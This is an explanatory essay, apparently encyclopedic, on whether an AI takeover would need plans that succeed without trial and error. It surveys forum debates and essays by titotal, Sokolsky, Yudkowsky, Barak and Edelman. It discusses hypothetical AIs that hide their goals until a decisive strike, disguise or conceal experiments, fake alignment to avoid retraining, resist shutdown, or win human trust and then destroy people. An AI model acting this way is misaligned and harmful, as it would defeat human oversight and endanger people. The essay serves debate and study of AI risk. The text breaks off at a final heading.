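# Does AI catastrophe require plans that succeed without trial and error?

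## The question and the terms in which it is argued

Arguments about catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) concern a future in which AI systems kill most people or permanently take control of the world. The best-known version begins with a superintelligence, an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. The system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. It then gains control of the world against human wishes, which writers on the subject call a takeover.

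Much of the debate about AI catastrophe is about an AI's goals and whether developers can give it the ones they want. A smaller debate is about how an AI could take over. Human inventors work by trial and error. They act, see the result and change the next attempt. The smaller debate asks whether an AI bent on takeover would have to do without this and rely on a one-shot plan, which is fixed in advance and must succeed the first time the AI carries it out, with no experiment before it and no correction during it. Some critics think that the case for catastrophe depends on such a plan and that no AI could produce one. Others reject this argument, though they also disagree with one another.

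### The exchange of 2023

In May 2023 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal posted *The bullseye framework* on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the argument about AI risk takes place. In the essay, titotal argued that imminent AI doom is unlikely. Part of the argument was that conquering the world would involve problems no computer can solve exactly, so the AI would have to experiment, and experiments would take time, expose it to bad luck and give people a chance to catch it.

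A commenter called RobertM replied that this part of the essay rested almost entirely on that inference. RobertM granted that human-level intelligence can see no obvious plan for world domination that is very likely to succeed, but thought it would be surprising if physics ruled one out. RobertM then made the claim that shapes this debate, which is that nobody treats an AI predicting a successful plan in one go, with no experiments and no course correction (changing a plan while carrying it out, in response to what happens), as a precondition for doom. Nobody, RobertM wrote, treats it even as "a substantial chunk of their doom %", where "doom %" is forum shorthand for the probability a person gives to catastrophe.

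Another commenter, TAG, answered by quoting Eliezer Yudkowsky, the most prominent advocate of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone. Yudkowsky had written that if somebody builds a too-powerful AI under present conditions, he expects every human being and all life on Earth to die "shortly thereafter". TAG said that anyone who writes this is assuming exactly what RobertM says nobody assumes, "particularly given the 'shortly'". A further reply was that Yudkowsky had explicitly said his model does not require this assumption. The next commenter doubted that, because so many of his arguments depend on everyone dying soon after the AI appears.

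TAG's inference needs a premise that the thread never states, which is that experiments are slow. "Shortly" is a claim about time, while a one-shot plan is defined by the number of attempts. Someone who expects the experiments to take weeks can also expect everyone to die soon after the AI is completed, but someone who expects them to take thirty years cannot, unless the AI skips them. RobertM leaned toward the shorter estimate, asking how much a few extra months of experiments would help us when the monitoring that titotal wanted to rely on did not exist. Another commenter also thought the crux was the timescale, since having fifty or seventy years to work on the problem would make the situation totally different. In reply to a critic, titotal said that the essay was mostly aimed at "imminent certain doom" and that the longer run was much harder to predict.

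Nikita Sokolsky had asked the question a year earlier, in *Contra EY: Can AGI destroy us without trial & error?* (June 2022). (EY is Yudkowsky, and AGI, artificial general intelligence, is an AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities.) Sokolsky was responding to *AGI Ruin*, an essay Yudkowsky had published the week before. The essay is also on the site of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that warns of extinction from AI. *AGI Ruin* describes how a hostile AI might kill everyone. In this scenario, the AI emails DNA sequences to firms that make proteins to order, then persuades or bribes someone to mix the proteins in a beaker, which produces a microscopic factory. The factory builds bacteria-sized machines that spread through the atmosphere, hide in people's bloodstreams and strike on a timer.

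Nothing goes wrong in Yudkowsky's story. No protein misfolds, and no batch comes back from the supplier with a defect. Sokolsky called this an "unstated assumption" and was surprised by how little objection it had met. But Yudkowsky presents the story as a "lower-bound model", meaning the least one should expect from a sufficiently powerful mind. The story is an example of a sufficient means, so the argument may still hold without it if it has other support. This is why critics and defenders spend so much effort on what the argument "requires".

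The question is harder to assess because the argument for catastrophe has no agreed text. The AI company Mechanize complained about this in an essay that LessWrong carries as *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*. Mechanize said that its critics claim its work will destroy the world, yet it could find no standard argument to answer. It chose *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, as the nearest thing to a canonical case.

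### What "without trial and error" can mean

The phrase covers at least three different demands on the AI, and people in the debate shift between them. A burglar who wants the contents of a safe can illustrate the differences.

On the strictest reading, a one-shot plan allows no experiments at any stage. A burglar following such a plan has never touched a lock. He reads about locks, studies a floor plan and decides every movement in advance. Then one night he breaks in, and he doesn't change the plan once he is inside.

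A looser reading allows a burglar to experiment as long as nobody sees him fail. He can try door handles along the street for months, come back with other tools and fail repeatedly. He loses an evening each time he fails unnoticed. But if he wakes the neighbours, they call the police, and everyone on the street then buys a better lock.

Alternatively, the burglar may practise as openly as he likes. He buys the same model of safe, takes a locksmith's course and spends a year practising in his garage with the door open. Only a mistake during the real burglary can't be undone.

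These are very different requirements for an AI. A proof that no mind could succeed without any experiments would not rule out the garage scenario, which is where Sokolsky expects trouble. He forecast that AGI would appear around 2040 and that people would come to trust it. Over at least thirty years, it would persuade them to hand over the world's supply chains and to run its complicated experiments, supposedly for their own benefit. Once it no longer needed them, it would destroy them. Sokolsky, who first pressed the objection from trial and error, therefore still expects catastrophe. He disagrees with Yudkowsky about how soon it would come, and about whether people could use the intervening decades to manage what the AI can do in the physical world.

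Yudkowsky's own writing supports two readings. In the beaker story, the AI seems to succeed without practice, like the burglar who has never touched a lock. His general description of a misaligned AI in MIRI's version of *AGI Ruin* is much less demanding. It says such a system would give no sign of its real goals until it had "near-certainty of victory from the moment of their first overt strike". This allows the AI to try out anything beforehand that doesn't reveal those goals. The difference may explain why the people in the 2023 thread came to opposite conclusions about what he believes.

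RobertM and titotal disagree about visible failure, although RobertM's best-known line is about experiments in general. When titotal wrote that an AI's experiments might give it away, RobertM answered that this assumes an AI clever enough to want things and pursue them but not clever enough to see that its attempt will fail. RobertM suspected that this range of ability is narrow and perhaps empty. That claim is about how well the AI judges its own chances, so arguments about proteins or computing power won't settle it. Yudkowsky accepts that visible failure is damaging. He applies the point to a well-meaning project in which people use an AI to destroy all the world's AI chips before a rival can build something worse. He says nobody would get a thousand failed tries at that, "because people will notice".

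Even rehearsing openly cannot reproduce every condition of the real attempt. Nuclear strategy has the same difficulty. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing a podcast conversation about AI and nuclear weapons, stresses that no country can test a real first strike, or a real malware campaign, against the actual target, which makes it nearly impossible to be confident that one would work. Similarly, an AI that had practised for decades would still be making its final move for the first time. The size of this handicap depends on how closely the practice resembled the real thing and how much room the final move leaves for course correction.

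A takeover could also involve more than one move. A commenter on Sokolsky's post predicted many kinds of attack at once, none of them certain to work, whose number would overwhelm humanity. Another commenter asked people to distinguish three worries: a single undetectable attack with a high chance of success, many attacks that humans could not beat, and many attacks that humans might beat but could not be confident of beating. In the last two cases an individual attack can fail, even in public, without ending the campaign, so none of the three readings describes them well. Someone replied that the AI could not begin such a campaign until it was fairly sure of surviving without human help, since people who noticed the growing problems might destroy its hardware. If so, the AI would again need a long and quiet preparation.

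### Two different first tries

People also say "you only get one try" about humanity. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that humanity must get alignment, the work of giving an AI the goals its developers intend, right on the "first critical try". This is the first time that humans must rely on an AI that could take over if it were misaligned, so that a mistake cannot be undone. Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, ties the idea to the moment when AIs first gain a decisive strategic advantage, by which he means roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if they try. A single AI may have this advantage, or a group of AIs may have it only together. An AI with good goals could have the advantage and never use it, but the try would still be critical because the outcome would depend on whether its goals were good.

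Yudkowsky returned to the subject in May 2026 with *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, which compares the task humanity faces with artificial superintelligence (ASI) to launching a space probe. NASA's engineers had earlier probes to learn from and knew the relevant physics, but they still lost contact with the Mars Observer after 330 days of flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. He argues that a project can be one-shot even when its parts can be retried. The founders of a shoe company can redesign the shoe many times, but they usually get only one attempt at the company. Similarly, developers can run any number of experiments on weak AIs and still get only one attempt at the first AI that could defeat them. People who accept this argument disagree about how much of what developers learn from weak systems will apply to that attempt.

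The human requirement and the AI's requirement are easy to confuse because "one-shot" is used for both. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *We will be around in 30 years* argues that the AI has the same problem as we do, because it too must get it right on the first try, and to learn physics it must run lots of experiments undetected. The parallel is partly fair, but neither requirement implies the other. An AI might bungle fifty experiments in secret and then reach a decisive strategic advantage. It would not have needed a one-shot plan, but the humans who trusted it would still have used up their only try. Another AI might strike too early and lose. It would have failed at a plan that had to work the first time, but humans would get another try. They would also get a "warning shot", the field's term for a failed or limited harmful act by an AI that alerts people to the danger. So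 a critic who shows that AIs cannot plan without trial and error has not yet shown that humans will have second chances. The critic must also show that the AI's errors would be noticed in time and that people would act on them.

### Four positions

Two factual questions recur throughout the debate: how far reasoning can replace experiments, and what happens when an attempt fails. The participants fall into four camps, depending on how they answer these questions and whether they think the answers matter.

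Sokolsky and titotal hold that a takeover would need many experiments in the physical world, and that an AI could not run them quickly and unhindered. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence would need few of them, because a much better mind can learn more from the same evidence and so work out in advance much of what humans have to discover in the laboratory.

RobertM's answer in the thread belongs to a different line of defence, which holds that the AI can experiment as much as it needs to, secretly or with permission, and correct its course as it goes. How long an AI can work on a task without losing track of what it is doing therefore matters. Researchers measure this by the AI's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human.

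The remaining camp thinks that catastrophe could come without a plan. One route is gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state. A commenter on *The bullseye framework* came close to this view in reply to titotal, arguing that if AIs keep becoming more capable faster than humans do, it makes no difference whether they eliminate us as a danger or outcompete us, and that it could take a long time.

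## The case that a takeover needs experiments an AI could not run unhindered

The sceptics rarely set out their whole case in one place. Assembled from several essays, it runs like this:

1. To take over, an AI would need technology that nobody has built yet, or precise control over how people and events develop.
2. It could not get either by reasoning alone, so it would have to experiment.
3. Experiments take time, need human help and leave signs that people can see.
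4. People would therefore have a chance to stop the AI before it was ready.

Different critics defend different parts of this list. The conclusion, in the last line, is only that people would have a chance to act, since they might see the experiments and do nothing about them.

### How long new technology takes

In *Contra EY*, Sokolsky looks at the fastest engineering on record, because humans are the only general intelligence whose speed anyone can measure. He begins with Stripe co-founder Patrick Collison's online list of quick projects. Lockheed designed and built the P-80 fighter in 143 days. Moderna produced the first batch of its covid-19 vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus. But these teams built on decades of earlier work. Sokolsky thinks an AI trying to build Yudkowsky's microscopic factory would lack that foundation, as the Wright brothers did.

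So he turns to inventions that had little to build on. The Wrights took four years to build their first successful aeroplane, and mass production began 23 years later. Submarines took 63 years to go from proof of concept to a vessel that could sink a warship. By his count, mRNA vaccines took 36 years to go from first synthesis to mass production, and LEDs and digital cameras each took about thirty years to become competitive products. He bases his estimate of at least thirty years on these cases.

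These intervals measure different things. The Wrights' four years is the time to a machine that flew, while the 23 years after it is the time to a mass-market product, which an AI building a weapon might not need. The length of an interval also depends on where the count starts. Sokolsky counts forty years to the atomic bomb from Einstein's theory of relativity, but physicists discovered nuclear fission only at the end of 1938, and the bomb followed in less than seven years. A commenter on the post thought it would be more accurate to count from when people began working on a problem deliberately, and gave submarines as a case where people had lacked pressure to go further.

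Sokolsky doubts that intelligence would shorten the wait by much. He grants that an AGI might out-think all of humanity together, would never sleep and would waste no time on coordination. But it would run on "motionless computers", and people would have to do its laboratory work until it had machines of its own. He adds that research is getting harder, citing *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2018), in which the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that the research effort behind computer chips had grown 18-fold since 1971 while chip density kept growing at about the same rate. Sokolsky infers that an AI, too, would need ever more resources. But the figures can also be read less comfortingly, because chip makers did keep up the pace by adding researchers, and an AI that can run many copies of itself can add researchers easily.

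The most concrete evidence for slowness comes from a commenter called anonymousaisafety, whom Sokolsky quotes at length. The commenter says no factory works the way people on the forum often imagine, where an AI hacks it and makes it produce something new. Even a highly automated factory makes a particular product, needs physical adjustments before it can make another, and relies on people to bring in materials and finish the assembly. Engineers also design a product before they design the tools to make it, so nobody can build the AI's factory in advance. Even with all the right machines in place, turning raw material into a new chip takes roughly 14 to 24 weeks. The commenter can easily imagine a superintelligence shortening this, and wonders whether it would take ten weeks or one. Buying the factory or persuading its owner would not remove the delays.

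But these are delays of weeks or months. Thirty years is enough for 65 successive rounds of building and testing at 24 weeks a round, or 1,560 at one week a round. Sokolsky's estimate therefore depends on how many rounds the AI would need, and his historical examples give no way of counting them.

His case is stronger on the AI's survival. He retells *I, Pencil*, a pamphlet about how making a pencil takes trees, saws, trucks, railways, graphite from Sri Lanka, castor beans for the lacquer, and the labour of tens of millions of people. An AI needs chips and electricity, which are much harder to make than pencils. If it killed everyone before it had replaced human labour, it would soon stop running. If it tried and failed, people would turn against every machine capable of running it. An AI with any lasting goal therefore has to build a replacement for much of the world economy before it attacks,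 and that would be hard to do quickly or secretly.

An AI that didn't care about surviving, which Sokolsky calls "YOLO AGI" (from "you only live once"), could skip the decades of trial and error. It might fake a nuclear attack to provoke a real one, or design a virus as lethal as HIV and as contagious as measles. Sokolsky answers that humans can already carry out some of these schemes without AI, so AI makes an existing danger somewhat worse, and that the rest need new technology, which would still take decades of trial and error. His claim that the existing danger would get only "somewhat" worse is weak. A commenter replied that they would be much more than somewhat more worried if a nation state had firmly decided to do anything on Sokolsky's list in order to kill humanity, and that an AI could hide its work better than a state can.

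Most of Sokolsky's argument applies to a plan with no experiments at any stage. It is much weaker against an AI that experiments with permission, as the AI does in his own forecast of catastrophe. One commenter agreed that an AGI would need lots of trial and error but was unsure that it would have to be as slow as humans are. The commenter thought secrecy might be a serious constraint, but that with human cooperation the AI would probably develop technology a good deal faster than we do. The AI would then have to choose between hiding its work and doing it quickly, and working quickly would require people to trust it. Another commenter accepted most of Sokolsky's complaints but still doubted that we would have more than a year after the release of an AGI that could plan and reason as well as most accountants. This commenter promised a long explanation but never published an argument for the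 one-year figure.

### The narrower argument about nanobots

Yudkowsky cited AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, as a sign of what a superintelligence could do with molecules. Sokolsky replied that AlphaFold in 2022 gave a single stable shape for each protein and could not handle complexes of several proteins. Later versions do predict complexes, but he also objected more broadly that predicting simple structures is a long way from designing a factory without experiments.

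Another critic raised this objection only about nanobots, meaning self-copying microscopic machines of a new, non-biological kind. The critic argued that an AI cannot infer anything from no data, however much it can infer from a little. Nobody has measured how the parts of such a machine behave together. To find out, the AI would need first-rate laboratories, carefully specified experiments and a series of prototypes, with a detailed report on how each one failed. In a later exchange the critic said that even 10,000 parallel attempts would not be enough, because the AI would need to learn from the results of some attempts before it could design better ones.

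The critic anticipated four objections. The first is that an AI might design a nanobot that works the first time, as an experienced engineer often can with a circuit board. But the engineer uses chips whose behaviour other people have already studied thoroughly, and nobody has parts like that for nanomachines. The second is that the AI could simulate the whole machine. The critic thought the calculation would be too large, even though physicists know the relevant laws. The third is that the AI might start from living cells, which already copy themselves. It would still need a lot of research to make them form a network that could run software and connect to the internet. The fourth is that the AI might experiment in secret or disguise its experiments as useful work. The critic conceded that this could matter in the long run, but argued that over shorter periods the AI would need data about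 nanomachines in particular, which experiments on other subjects wouldn't supply.

The answer about disguise holds only while people keep AIs away from the relevant research. An AI employed to develop nanotechnology would get the right data openly, with funding. The critic recognized this problem and suggested keeping AI out of biotechnology laboratories for now and watching worldwide for technologies that a takeover would probably need. Yudkowsky replied to the style of reasoning, which he said would have led people in 2008 to rule out AlphaFold.

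This critic claims much less than Sokolsky. The critic argues that people could delay nanobots by years if they chose to, but that more automated factories, better robots or further research on nanomachines could weaken this argument over the coming decades. There are probably far easier ways to kill everyone, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war, and an AI might do it by accident, but it would then have no supply of new chips or power to sustain itself. The critic also accepts that an AI could gain control of people and institutions without nanobots, by turning humans against each other.

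This last concession changes the order of events. In Yudkowsky's story, the new technology comes first and gives the AI control. A commenter on *The bullseye framework*, making the strongest case they could for the sceptics, suggested that building advanced factories might take so much physical work that an AI could do it only after conquering the world. In that case, the factories can't explain the conquest. But an AI that had gained control by other means could then run its experiments with nobody able to stop it.

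### Failed attempts as warnings

Experiments matter, titotal argues, because people might notice them in time. The essay sorts possible AIs into four groups by whether they want to take over the world and whether they could.

| | Does not want to take over | Wants to take over |
|---|---|---|
| **Could not take over** | Flawed tool | Warning shot |
| **Could take over** | Friendly superman | Human extinction |

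People who expect doom think AI development is heading for the bottom right-hand corner, but titotal thinks it will stay in the top row for a very long time, because defeating all of humanity is so difficult. Any AI there that tries to take over will lose. People will then watch other AIs more closely, which will make the next attempt harder. More money and researchers will also go into AI safety, so the next AI will be less likely to have takeover as a goal.

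One reason to expect AIs to stay in the top row is titotal's belief that every plan for world domination contains steps no AI can compute. Some calculations are too large for any computer. Others lack the necessary information, and titotal's example is guessing a stranger's password on the first try from a log of their chats. Going from examples like these to every plan is a big generalisation, and an AI needs only one plan that works. RobertM pointed out that people do uncomputable things all the time, because they seldom need an exact result. Nobody could arrange every atom the way a nuclear explosion leaves it, but people can blow up a city. The AI in the password example could, for example, send the stranger a fake login page instead. That is also an experiment, but a failed attempt would look like ordinary junk mail.

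Another argument, from titotal, is that an AI unlikely to win may not wait until it is stronger, as writers often assume it will, because other AIs will be getting stronger too. An AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips and one that wants to fill it with staplers cannot both succeed. Suppose an AI gives itself a 10% chance of winning today, but expects that if it waits, a more powerful rival will arrive first and leave it a 2% chance. If it cares only about winning, it should attack today, even though it will probably lose. The humans who defeat it then learn what other AIs may be planning.

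RobertM's reply applies here: only a narrow range of AIs would rebel without realizing they would lose. RobertM adds that this range may not exist if developers build on today's language models, because those models have "genre savviness", having learned from many stories how a premature robot rebellion turns out.

The reply works well against an AI that attacks by mistake, but less well against the AI with a 10% chance. That AI has judged its position correctly and attacks because waiting would be worse, so better judgement would give it no reason to hold back. RobertM allowed that early rebellion seemed possible, but still thought it depended on the narrow range, and admitted to not having thought the question through.

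Recent writing by people who take takeover seriously also includes AIs that act under pressure. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a scenario by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, an earlier and widely read story about the next few years of AI. In the new scenario, two rival companies are only a month behind the leader, whose best AI turns out to be misaligned. In one ending of *AI 2027*, the company shut its misaligned AI down, but the group now thinks an AI that capable might plausibly resist. An AI facing shutdown has the same reason to act early as one facing a rival. The scenario doesn't support the other half of titotal's argument, that an AI forced to act early would lose.

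Another difficulty is that the warning makes a large difference only if people can use it quickly, for example by halting the development of new models. The AI in the example attacks because it expects a stronger AI to arrive soon. If it expects a misaligned one, and is right, the warning reaches humans shortly before they face an opponent they may be unable to beat. If it expects one with good goals, humans were going to be fairly safe without the warning.

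In one of titotal's illustrative stories, each AI that can imagine a takeover has a one-in-a-million chance of being friendly and a one-in-a-billion chance of being able to conquer the world. Almost all of them are therefore hostile and beatable. Some rebel and lose, and the public reaction leads to new designs with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being friendly. After another round of failures the chance is 50:50, and friendly AIs can help guard against the rest. The numbers are invented to show how the process could work. But even at these favourable odds, a billion hostile AIs would on average include one that could win, so people would have to react before developers had run anywhere near that many.

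Titotal's argument applies mostly to one of the three meanings of "without trial and error", the one in which an AI can experiment as long as nobody sees it fail. It makes failures look harder to hide than defenders suppose. It is weaker against an AI that waits for decades because no rival or shutdown threatens it.

### Long plans in an unpredictable world

An AI might try to take over by steering people and events over many years, with little new technology. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), argue that superior intelligence would give it only a limited advantage in doing so. They doubt strategies so elaborate that ordinary people could not follow them, which they call "3-dimensional chess".

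They expect AI to surpass today's humans at hacking and at parts of scientific discovery, and they accept, for the sake of argument, that someone may build an AI that can plan over years. They ask how much better that AI would be than its opponents. They call a goal short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits, as with a bridge design or a piece of software. A goal is long-term if nobody can judge the strategy with confidence until it has run its course, as with a plan to raise a company's value over ten years or to take over the world.

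Barak and Edelman argue that humans would lose control only if powerful AIs with long-term goals were far more useful in several key fields than any AI without such goals. Otherwise people could do their work with AIs that had only short-term goals, and a hostile AI with long-term goals would face humans who also had superhuman engineers and security experts. Barak and Edelman compare two imaginary firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other made up entirely of AIs. They doubt that the second firm would have a decisive edge.

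The main argument for this view is that prediction gets harder the further ahead one looks. An advanced weather model easily beats a rule of thumb at forecasting tomorrow's weather, but neither does better than the seasonal average for a day many months away. If politics and business behave the same way, extra intelligence helps a great deal over days or weeks but much less over decades.

Barak and Edelman use test scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations as evidence that this holds for human decisions. Men who became doctors had scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees about 0.85, and members of parliament about 0.7. If fast information processing were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman say, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the mean.

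In the same table, however, chief executives of larger firms scored higher than those doing the same kind of long-term job at smaller ones. The average on the test's scale was 5.8 at firms with 10 to 24 employees, 6.2 at those with 25 to 249, and 6.7 at those with 250 or more. The data also cover only the range of human ability, so they are weak evidence about a mind far outside it. RobertM thinks that even within this range the evidence favours the opposite view, because social scientists have repeatedly found that more intelligent people are better at accomplishing their goals.

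Barak and Edelman also doubt that developers could easily train a long-term planner. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and receives a reward when it succeeds. If the reward comes only after *H* steps, and each step has a probability *p* of leading to a dead end, the chance of reaching the reward is (1 − *p*)<sup>*H*</sup>. With a 1% risk at each step, the system gets through 100 steps about 37% of the time and through 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 tries. AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go, could keep starting new games, but nobody can restart the world to test another strategy. Barak and Edelman wrote this when reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games. Developers have since used it to train language models that work for hours on programming tasks, so the obstacle was smaller than it looked for tasks of that length. Takeover plans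 that last for years are still much longer than anything developers can rehearse.

The argument is strongest against a plan fixed in advance. Even an AI that had practised openly for years could not write down a ten-year strategy and expect events to follow it. But a planner that checks the results and adjusts every week needs to predict only a week ahead, which is where Barak and Edelman expect intelligence to help most. Human leaders already manage long projects this way. Barak and Edelman could answer that humans with good AI advisers would also adjust every week, and that an AI would need a large advantage over them to win. The dispute therefore depends on how well equipped the humans would be and whether their AIs would be loyal.

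A commenter on *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* thought the essay overlooked a threat to the loyalty of AI assistants that researchers call deceptive alignment. Suppose an AI picks up some long-term goal during training. It has a reason to perform well on whatever short-term task its developers set, because good performance keeps training from changing that goal. It therefore looks like the short-term assistant its developers wanted. People who use such assistants to defend themselves against a hostile long-term planner might then be relying on long-term planners too. The commenter thought that only one of the essay's six main claims bore on this danger, the claim that developers may be able to extract useful short-term components from a long-term system.

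Barak and Edelman recommend more work on prevention, such as software that is provably secure against hacking, which would also protect people from human criminals. That recommendation, like the last line of the sceptics' argument, depends on people acting before a disaster. Another commenter, on the LessWrong copy of *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, doubted that they would. The commenter noted that researchers had already observed AIs gaming their reward signals, and that each finding persuaded a few people while most went on as before, much as they had with decades of data on climate change. The commenter predicted that most of the events people now expect to make everyone take the problem seriously will either pass with little notice or not happen before the catastrophe.

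## The case that a superintelligence would need few experiments

Yudkowsky thinks sceptics underestimate how much a far better mind could learn from evidence that people already have. If he is right, an AI could skip most of the slow, visible work that would give people a chance to stop it. His best-known illustration is a microscopic factory that grows from mail-order proteins, which critics have attacked for years.

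### What the nanotechnology story is for

Yudkowsky told an earlier version of the story in 2008. In it, the first machine to form in the beaker is crude but can take instructions, perhaps as vibrations from a loudspeaker attached to the beaker, and the AI uses it to build better ones. The loudspeaker, which is missing from the 2022 version, would let the AI adjust its plan once the first machine existed. In either version, the AI could order a second batch if the first one failed. So the AI would not strictly need a plan that works on the first try.

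Yudkowsky offers the nanotechnology scenario as an example, not a forecast. In *AGI Ruin*, he calls it "the concrete example I usually use", and even titotal, who investigated the scenario in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, describes it as a lower bound. Similarly, a club chess player who can see one way a grandmaster might beat him expects to lose at least that badly, though he doesn't expect the game to go that way.

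Yudkowsky also doesn't say that an AI would need nanotechnology. His essay, which MIRI also publishes, lists several AIs that people would have to get right the first time. One hacks other computers and builds something smarter than itself on them. Another is so good at manipulating people that it needs only a way to communicate with them. A third does build nanotechnology, but with its developers' permission, so it could run as many experiments as they were willing to pay for.

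In a later forum exchange, someone suggested that Yudkowsky replace nanotechnology with something more familiar, such as a series of engineered pandemics. He answered that pandemics could not replace it in his argument because an AI needs its own factories before it can do without people, a point Sokolsky also stresses. But he also said he expected that a superintelligence could rebuild a collapsed economy with existing robots. On that view, nanotechnology is one way to get the factories, but not a necessary one.

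Someone in the 2023 thread claimed that Yudkowsky had "explicitly clarified" whether he thinks an AI could manage without a one-shot plan, but gave no quotation or link, and *AGI Ruin* contains no such statement. The clearest statements came later. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) compares a superintelligence to the chess program Stockfish, which always tries to win but changes its plan as soon as an opponent gets in the way, so the AI it describes would not follow a plan fixed in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares also now accept that even brilliant reasoners must sometimes wait for experimental results. TAG was therefore wrong about what Yudkowsky's position requires, at least as he now states it.

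Yudkowsky's argument still depends on the nanotechnology story, because a lower bound is only as good as the evidence that somebody could reach it. He says he uses nanotechnology because people have analysed in detail what such machines could do. But the best-known analysis, K. Eric Drexler's book *Nanosystems* (1992), is about what physics permits, whereas the sceptics dispute how many experiments it would take to get from today's knowledge to a working machine.

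If the sceptics won that dispute, Yudkowsky would lose his main example but could still point to the other routes. He would find it harder to defend the claim that everyone might die "within the same second". One forum commenter argued that "easy" nanotechnology is central to the version in which people get no warning and the AI wins uncontested. The commenter thought this version was probably true if an AI could build and debug its first self-copying factory without a long series of slow, expensive steps, and unlikely otherwise.

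### Getting more from the same evidence

Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that minds much smarter than ours would need less evidence than we do to arrive at an idea. There is a limit to how much any mind can learn from a given amount of evidence, but he thinks it is very high. Each bit that an observer could not already predict can rule out at most half of the probability spread over the competing hypotheses. At that rate, 20 bits are enough to pick one hypothesis out of a million equally likely ones, and 300 bits to pick one out of roughly 10<sup>90</sup>, while a single photograph contains millions of bits.

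Eliezer Yudkowsky once wrote that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would invent general relativity as a hypothesis. An opponent of the nanobot critic thought "might" would be safer than "would", but pointed out that ordinary data contains faint traces of relativity. It slightly affects the colours in any photograph taken in sunlight, and satellite timing systems have to allow for it.

But data helps an AI choose between hypotheses only if they predict different data. Two theories about how a tiny gear sticks to its axle, for example, predict the same everyday photographs. Ordinary data may reveal a lot about the basic laws of physics, which we mostly know already, and very little about parts that nobody has built. An AI could in principle work out from the laws how those parts would behave, but it would then be short of computing power rather than evidence, and more webcam data would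 not help.

One commenter guessed that a team of people who spent a billion years designing nanotechnology, with almost no experiments and a total of 10<sup>30</sup> computer operations for simulations, would have perhaps a 40% chance of success. The commenter was very uncertain about this figure, but expected a superintelligence more capable than this team to do better. The same commenter thought the question mattered little, because weaker AIs would make humanity obsolete before such a superintelligence existed.

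Yudkowsky's favourite precedent is AlphaZero, which surpassed everything humans knew about Go after about a day of games against itself. It could practise so quickly because it had the exact rules, which made a simulated game as good as a real one. This is good evidence that an AI can overtake people without human teachers, but no evidence that it can do without practice when nobody can give it the rules.

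Yudkowsky doesn't think an AI will always be able to practise the task itself, even when it is working on our behalf. Nobody could feasibly carry out a million training runs that each end in a failure to build nanotechnology, so an AI that succeeded would have to use abilities it had learned on other tasks. He infers that any AI strong enough to protect the world from rival AIs must be able to perform well far outside its training. But a developer who doubts this is possible could equally conclude that no such AI will exist until somebody finds a feasible way for it to practise.

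### Six ways to test less

Yudkowsky and Soares address the objection in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They begin by conceding that a civilization that thinks a thousand times faster than ours would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster. They compare it to a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours spent riding a horse to the shop and back. A car ten times as fast cuts the ride to twelve minutes, but choosing the groceries still takes an hour, so the trip is only two and a half times faster. Even an infinitely fast car could make it only three times faster.

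Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI could use its fast thinking to reduce the time it spends waiting for experiments, and they describe six ways it could do so.

| What the AI does | Example or condition | Effect on testing |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the answer in existing observations | Robot controllers that learn in pure simulation | No test |
| Thinks of a quicker test | It must be about as reliable as the slow one | Less waiting |
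| Runs many rough tests in parallel | Together they must be as reliable as one good test | More tests, less waiting |
| Tests many things at once | Untangling the results must cost less than separate tests | Fewer tests |
| Builds faster equipment | One engineered bacterium that makes a whole set of drugs | Less waiting |
| Builds a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is right | The AI must be able to design for all ten | No test |

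Four of these six still involve experiments. The exceptions are finding the answer in old data and building for every guess. So Yudkowsky and Soares are mostly arguing that an AI could experiment quickly, which is all that the "shortly" in Yudkowsky's prediction requires.

They imagine a civilization of copies of people like Marie Curie and John von Neumann, running at 10,000 times our speed. A ten-week wait for a new chip would give these minds nearly two thousand years of thinking time to decide how to use it and how to get the next one sooner. But some experiments are hard to run in parallel. The nanobot critic expected each round of prototypes to depend on how the previous round had failed. If so, ten thousand parallel tests would still count as one round.

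Building a machine to work under every guess is most practical when there are few open questions. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of the GPS satellites, which they say had one clock that used Einstein's theory and one that did not. That was a single question with two answers. A machine with five separate unknowns and ten plausible answers to each would have to work in 100,000 cases.

Yudkowsky and Soares also cite the Human Genome Project, where researchers kept looking for what was slowing them down and fixing it. The project took thirteen years instead of the expected fifteen and came in $300 million under its $3 billion budget. Savings of about 13% in time and 10% in money are weak evidence that clever people can escape the limits of laboratory work. Yudkowsky and Soares can point out that most of the mapping happened in the final two years, with improved methods. Faster thinkers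 might have found those methods sooner. But people developed them while doing the work, so it is hard to tell how many of the first eleven years thought alone could have saved.

Space probes are a better illustration of what people do when tests are expensive. Engineers can't repeatedly test and fix a probe after launch, as they can with software, so they try to get everything right beforehand. They also give it general-purpose instruments controlled from Earth, in case somebody thinks of a new experiment later. An AI could plan its own rare experiments in the same way. But Yudkowsky has also used a space probe, the lost Mars Observer, to show how badly a project can go when people can't reach in and repair it. He would presumably answer that a superintelligence would be much better at this than NASA. Probes built by people can't show how much better it would have to be.

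### Einstein and the eclipse

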